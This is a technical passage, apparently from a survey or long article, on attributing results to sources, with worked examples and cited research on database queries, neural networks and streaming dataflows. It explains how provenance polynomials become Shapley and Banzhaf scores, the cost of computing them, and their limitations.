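The same limit applies to a cited review. The citation shows that the model classified the review as a complaint, but not which words it relied on, or whether it relied on the text at all. *Evergreen* measures citation quality by *provenance precision*, the share of cited judgements that match the reference labels. It was 0.94 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A correct judgement counts towards this score even if the model made it for the wrong reason.

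A citation is also not evidence of how the model wrote the original summary. In the test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and other models checked the claims afterwards. If the summary mentions good chicken salad and the system cites review 1, that review supports the claim, but Llama may have relied on review 3 or guessed. Removing the cited reviews and generating the summary again would test more directly what Llama used, but it could miss the influence of review 1 if review 3 was enough to produce the same sentence.

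## From a provenance expression to a contribution score

A provenance polynomial shows how sources combine to produce a result, but most attribution methods give each source a single contribution score. Converting the polynomial to scores requires a rule for dividing credit for terms that several sources produce jointly. The usual rules, the Shapley and Banzhaf values, come from game theory, where they measure what each member contributes to a group's earnings.

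### Shapley values

Suppose items arrive one at a time in random order, and we record how much the result changes when item i arrives. The *Shapley value* of i is the average of this change over all orders. If v(S) is the result when only the items in S are present, and there are n items, then

φ(i) = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the items in S arrive before i.

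In the three-tuple example, the answer (d, e) has the polynomial 2r² + rs. If each source tuple occurs once, the answer has 3 copies with both tuples present, 2 with r alone and none with s alone. Tuple r contributes 2 copies if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 2.5. Tuple s contributes 0 or 1, so its score is 0.5. For (f, e), with polynomial 2s² + rs, the scores are swapped, although the two answers have the same lineage.

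If we ask only whether (d, e) exists, the scores change. Tuple r alone is enough to produce the answer, but s alone is not, so r gets 1 and s gets 0. We therefore have to choose a semiring before computing a score.

When tokens can only be 0 or 1, the polynomial simplifies to 2r + rs, which makes the Shapley value easier to compute. It divides each joint term equally among its tokens, so tuple r gets 2 + ½ and s gets ½.

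### Why equal shares

Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, applied the score to database queries. They justify it by the axioms that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole result, measured from the result with no items.
- **Symmetry:** interchangeable items get equal scores.
- **Additivity:** if a result is the sum of two others, an item's score is the sum of its scores for those two.
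- **Null item:** an item that never changes the result gets 0.

(Without the null-item axiom, dividing every result equally among all items would also qualify.)

The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies all four axioms. Any result that depends only on which items are present can be written as a sum of terms like 2r and rs. For each term, the null-item axiom gives zero to items that don't appear in it, symmetry gives equal shares to the items that do, and efficiency fixes the total of those shares. By additivity, an item's score for the whole result is the sum of its shares from each term.

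For the running network with ReLU and inputs of 3 and 1, the presence-only expression is 6p + 6q − 2pq. Each input gets 6 from its own term and −1 from the joint term, so the scores are 5 and 5. Freezing the gates gave scores of 6 and 4. Both pairs add to 10, so efficiency does not show which is right.

The scores 5 and 5 are the Shapley values of 6p + 6q − 2pq, and the scores 6 and 4 are the Shapley values of the frozen network, 6p + 4q. The two methods divide the output in the same way but explain different functions. Equal scores seem more natural because either input alone gives an output of 6, and only 6p + 6q − 2pq describes what happens when the network runs again without an input. A score of 5 is still an average rather than the effect of any single deletion, since an input raises the output by 6 if it is added first and by 4 if it is added second.

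### Banzhaf values

The *Banzhaf value* adds up the same changes but gives every set S equal weight. Dividing the sum by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives an average, which is used below. Livshits and colleagues show that this average equals the causal effect, which is the expected difference an item makes when every other item is present with probability ½.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree for two items but can differ for three or more. If k items share a joint term, each gets 1/k of it under Shapley and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ under Banzhaf. Relevance propagation divided the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 differently depending on the order of multiplication. Shapley gives each factor 8, and Banzhaf gives each 6.

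Livshits and colleagues use a small database of researchers as an example. One query totals the citations of all papers with at least one author in the database. Alice wrote two papers, with 18 and 2 citations, Cathy wrote one with 12, and Bob, Cathy and David together wrote one with 8. Ellen has no papers.

| Author | Drop if deleted | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
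| Bob | 0 | 2⅔ | 2 |
| Cathy | 12 | 14⅔ | 14 |
| David | 0 | 2⅔ | 2 |
| Ellen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 40 | 38 |

Deleting Bob changes nothing because his co-authors still account for the joint paper. Scoring by single deletions therefore gives no author credit for its 8 citations, while the Shapley value divides them equally among the three authors. Under the Banzhaf value, Bob makes a difference only when both co-authors are absent, which is the case in a quarter of the possible combinations.

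### Computing scores from circuits

Dividing joint terms is easy once the expression is written out, but the expansion can be exponentially long. Deutch, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering*, avoid the expansion. In their example, a query asks whether one can fly from the United States to France with at most one connection. The answer is yes if the following expression is true:

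a₁ or ((a₂ or a₃) and (a₄ or a₅)) or (a₆ and a₇)

Here a₁ is a direct flight, a₂ to a₅ are flights into and out of London, and a₆ and a₇ connect through Munich. Deleting any single flight leaves the answer unchanged. The direct flight has a Shapley value of about 0.41, each London flight 0.11 and each Munich flight 0.08.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the answer's provenance as a Boolean expression.
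2. Compile it into a circuit in which the inputs of each "and" gate share no tokens and the inputs of each "or" gate are never true together.
3. With item i present, count the sets of each size that make the circuit true. Then do the same with i absent. The special form of the circuit makes this possible gate by gate, without listing the sets.
4. Multiply the difference between the two counts for each size by the fraction in the Shapley formula, and add up the results.

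Computing the scores from the provenance expression took at most 2.5 seconds for 98.67% of answers on a film database (IMDB) and 83.83% on TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries. Most of the remaining cases ran out of memory during compilation. For these, the researchers suggest a heuristic that ranks the tuples without computing their scores, usually within a few milliseconds. *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (2024) added both kinds of score to ProvSQL and found them practical for some realistic queries.

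### Easy and hard queries

Livshits and colleagues showed that, for yes-or-no join queries in which no table appears twice, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if the query is *hierarchical*, and that the problem is #P-hard otherwise. A query is hierarchical if, for every two variables, the sets of tables that contain them are disjoint or one set contains the other. The smallest hard query joins R(x), S(x, y) and T(y). Here x appears in R and S, and y appears in S and T, so the sets overlap but neither contains the other.

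The same boundary separates easy from hard queries in probabilistic databases. Deutch and colleagues explain part of this match by proving that, for every query, a fast way to compute probabilities gives a fast way to compute Shapley values. They leave open whether the reverse is always true. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) derives the same boundary from counting a Boolean formula's solutions.

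Totals are easier to attribute than other aggregates because Shapley values are additive, so each answer can be scored separately and the scores added. This doesn't work for other aggregates. With the maximum, for example, even the lowest salary in a department gets a share. If the three salaries are 20, 15 and 10, their Shapley values are 10⅚, 5⅚ and 3⅓.

In *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, Standke and Kimelfeld (2025) found the tractability boundary for several aggregates, again for queries that use each table once. A fast algorithm splits the database into parts, and how separate these parts must be depends on the aggregate.

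| Aggregate | What the parts must not share |
|---|---|
| Sum, count | No such restriction |
| Minimum, maximum | Source tuples |
| Average, median | Source tuples or answers |
| Test for duplicate values | Source tuples, answers or values |

For every query outside an aggregate's easy class, some way of assigning numbers to the answers makes the problem #P-hard.

### Practical scores for aggregate queries

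In *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering*, Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first practical attribution method for queries with aggregates. They write each result as a list of Boolean expressions paired with numbers, much like annotated values. For totals, they omit the semimodule rules, which do not work with truth values.

Two techniques make the method fast. *Lifting* finds tuples that play the same role in an expression and replaces them with a single variable. The other technique computes Banzhaf values as derivatives. For the running network, if p and q now stand for the probabilities that each input is present, the expected output is 6p + 6q − 2pq. Its derivative with respect to p is 6 − 2q, which is 5 when q is ½. Backpropagation through the compiled circuit computes all these derivatives at once, in time proportional to the circuit's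 size. Shapley values take longer, by a factor of up to the square of the number of tuples.

The researchers tested 301 queries on three databases, with a one-hour limit per expression. The table shows how often the method computed the Banzhaf values for every tuple in an expression.

| Database | SUM | MAX | Median time for MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H | 100% | 93.57% | 0.002 seconds |
| Academic | 100% | 78.26% | 0.003 seconds |
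| IMDB | 95.43% | 61.93% | 0.09 seconds |

The median times cover only runs that succeeded, and the slowest successful run took almost an hour. The Academic and IMDB queries had no aggregates, so the researchers added them and used randomly chosen values. They left averages for future work.

### Scores for neural networks

Large networks have no comparably compact circuit, so computing exact Shapley values generally means running the network on every selection of inputs. For 20 inputs, that takes more than a million runs. Most methods therefore sample random orders or selections.

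Sampling can miss rare effects. The earlier unit ReLU(1 − p₁ − … − pₙ) is on only when every input is absent. In any order, the first input added switches it off and the others change nothing, so each input's Shapley value is −1/n. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 random orders, about 37% of the inputs would never come first, so their estimates would be 0.

Another approach finds a short approximate expression and computes the scores from that. *ProxySPEX* trains decision trees to predict a model's output from the inputs that remain visible, then extracts the largest joint terms from the trees. This works because large terms tend to be nested. When the researchers dropped one input from a large term, the smaller set was also among the large terms more than 80% of the time. The method needed about a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, SPEX. The researchers also applied it to training images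 and to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where joint terms let them prune more heads than an additive model did.

### Do trained networks have few joint terms?

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) offer evidence that short expressions are enough. They chose ten parts of each image or text, or nine parts of each three-dimensional shape, and ran the model on every subset of those parts. They then fitted an expression of "and" and "or" terms. Depending on the model, an average of 10.2 to 79.1 terms had a noticeable effect, out of about 2,000 possible terms for images and texts and about 1,000 for shapes.

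The 100 largest terms predicted the outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The number of terms stayed roughly stable across model sizes, including language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The fitting method favours short expressions. It has about twice as many possible terms as outputs to match, so many expressions fit, and the method selects one whose coefficients have the smallest total size. The results therefore show that a short description exists, but not that the network computes its output that way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other descriptions are possible and that theirs is not fully equivalent to the network's function.

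The small number of inputs is a more serious limitation. Ten inputs give only 1,024 outputs, so describing them with 100 terms is about a tenfold reduction. The researchers also chose which inputs to use. For images, they took the ten most active of 25 blocks and left the others visible, and for texts they picked meaningful phrases by hand. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) partly addresses this objection by testing BERT on all 15 tokens of each sentence. SPEX, from a separate research group, provides stronger support because it handles about 1,000 inputs, although its terms are of a different kind.

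The theory also depends on conditions that do not always hold. Ren and colleagues tested three language models and found that between 10% and 15% of sentences violated the condition that the average output rises as more words become visible. These sentences still had fairly few large terms, averaging 43 to 80 out of 1,024, compared with 29 to 51 for the rest. But some tasks may require many terms. For example, whether a list contains an odd number of 1s depends on every input.

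*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) found about 22 large terms per image of a handwritten digit and 46 per small photograph. It also noted that nobody had proved sparsity for "and" and "or" terms together. Zhang and colleagues now give an upper bound for both together, but it is low only if positive and negative terms do not largely cancel, a condition they measured but did not prove.

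### What a score leaves out

Even an exact score discards most of the expression. The following three expressions all give x₁ and x₂ a Shapley value of 5.

| Expression | Output with both inputs | Output without x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 5p + 5q | 10 | 5 |
| 6p + 6q − 2pq | 10 | 6 |
| 10pq | 10 | 0 |

The scores alone therefore cannot meet the deletion requirement. A score of 0 can also be misleading. In 2p + 5q − 4pq, the first input has a Shapley value of 0, but deleting it raises the output from 3 to 5. This cannot happen with yes-or-no answers to positive queries, because adding a tuple never removes an answer. Bertossi, Livshits and colleagues (2024) note in *The Shapley Value in Database Management* that scores can be negative for other queries.

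Shapley scores can also predict outputs badly when inputs are redundant. For example, if any one of ten tuples is enough to produce an answer, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, so adding the scores of five tuples predicts 0.5 when the true value is 1. Over all selections of tuples, these predictions have an R² of about −280. *ProxySPEX* reports that SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based scores for machine learning, also had an R² below 0 in the tests of SPEX.

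One reply is that Shapley values are meant to divide a result fairly, not to predict it for every selection of tuples. They can still help someone decide which tuples to check first. The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values may matter little for that purpose, since Abramovich and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the two tended to rank tuples similarly. When joint effects matter, one can report the largest joint terms alongside the scores.

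Bertossi and colleagues defend the Shapley value as the only score that satisfies its axioms. But the axioms apply only after someone has defined v(S). Deutch and colleagues explain that for database tuples, v(S) is the query's result on a smaller table, while SHAP uses the model's expected output given the known features.

Suppose a model outputs x₁, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and x₂ always equals x₁. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and SHAP gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂. This result can be defended because x₂ helps predict the output, but does not show which features the model used. Replacing missing features with zero would give x₁ the full score of 1, but would require running the model on inputs where one feature is 0 and the other is 1, which never occur in the data.

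Livshits and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established why one measure of contribution is better than another. They favour the Shapley value for its axioms and its wide use in other fields.

### Attribution in streaming data

Database researchers have also borrowed the idea of attribution from work on neural networks. In *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows*, Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite that work as a precedent for measuring how much each source contributes to the output of a system that processes data continuously. Recording the provenance of every tuple is impractical at high event rates. They estimate that a system receiving a million events per second would add 3.6 billion provenance nodes per hour for the incoming data alone.

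The proposed method, *temporal attribution*, records how much data passes between processing steps in each time interval. In one example, a step that counts the items bought from an online shop receives 450, 775 and 775 records from three earlier steps. The system stores three links with these quantities instead of 2,000 separate links. Users can then compare sources over time, but cannot identify individual records or their order within an interval.

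A step can also supply many records without affecting the result. The step that handles page views, which the researchers describe as "non-contributing signals", sends 450 records, or 22.5% of the total. If those records add nothing to the count, the step's Shapley value for the count is 0.
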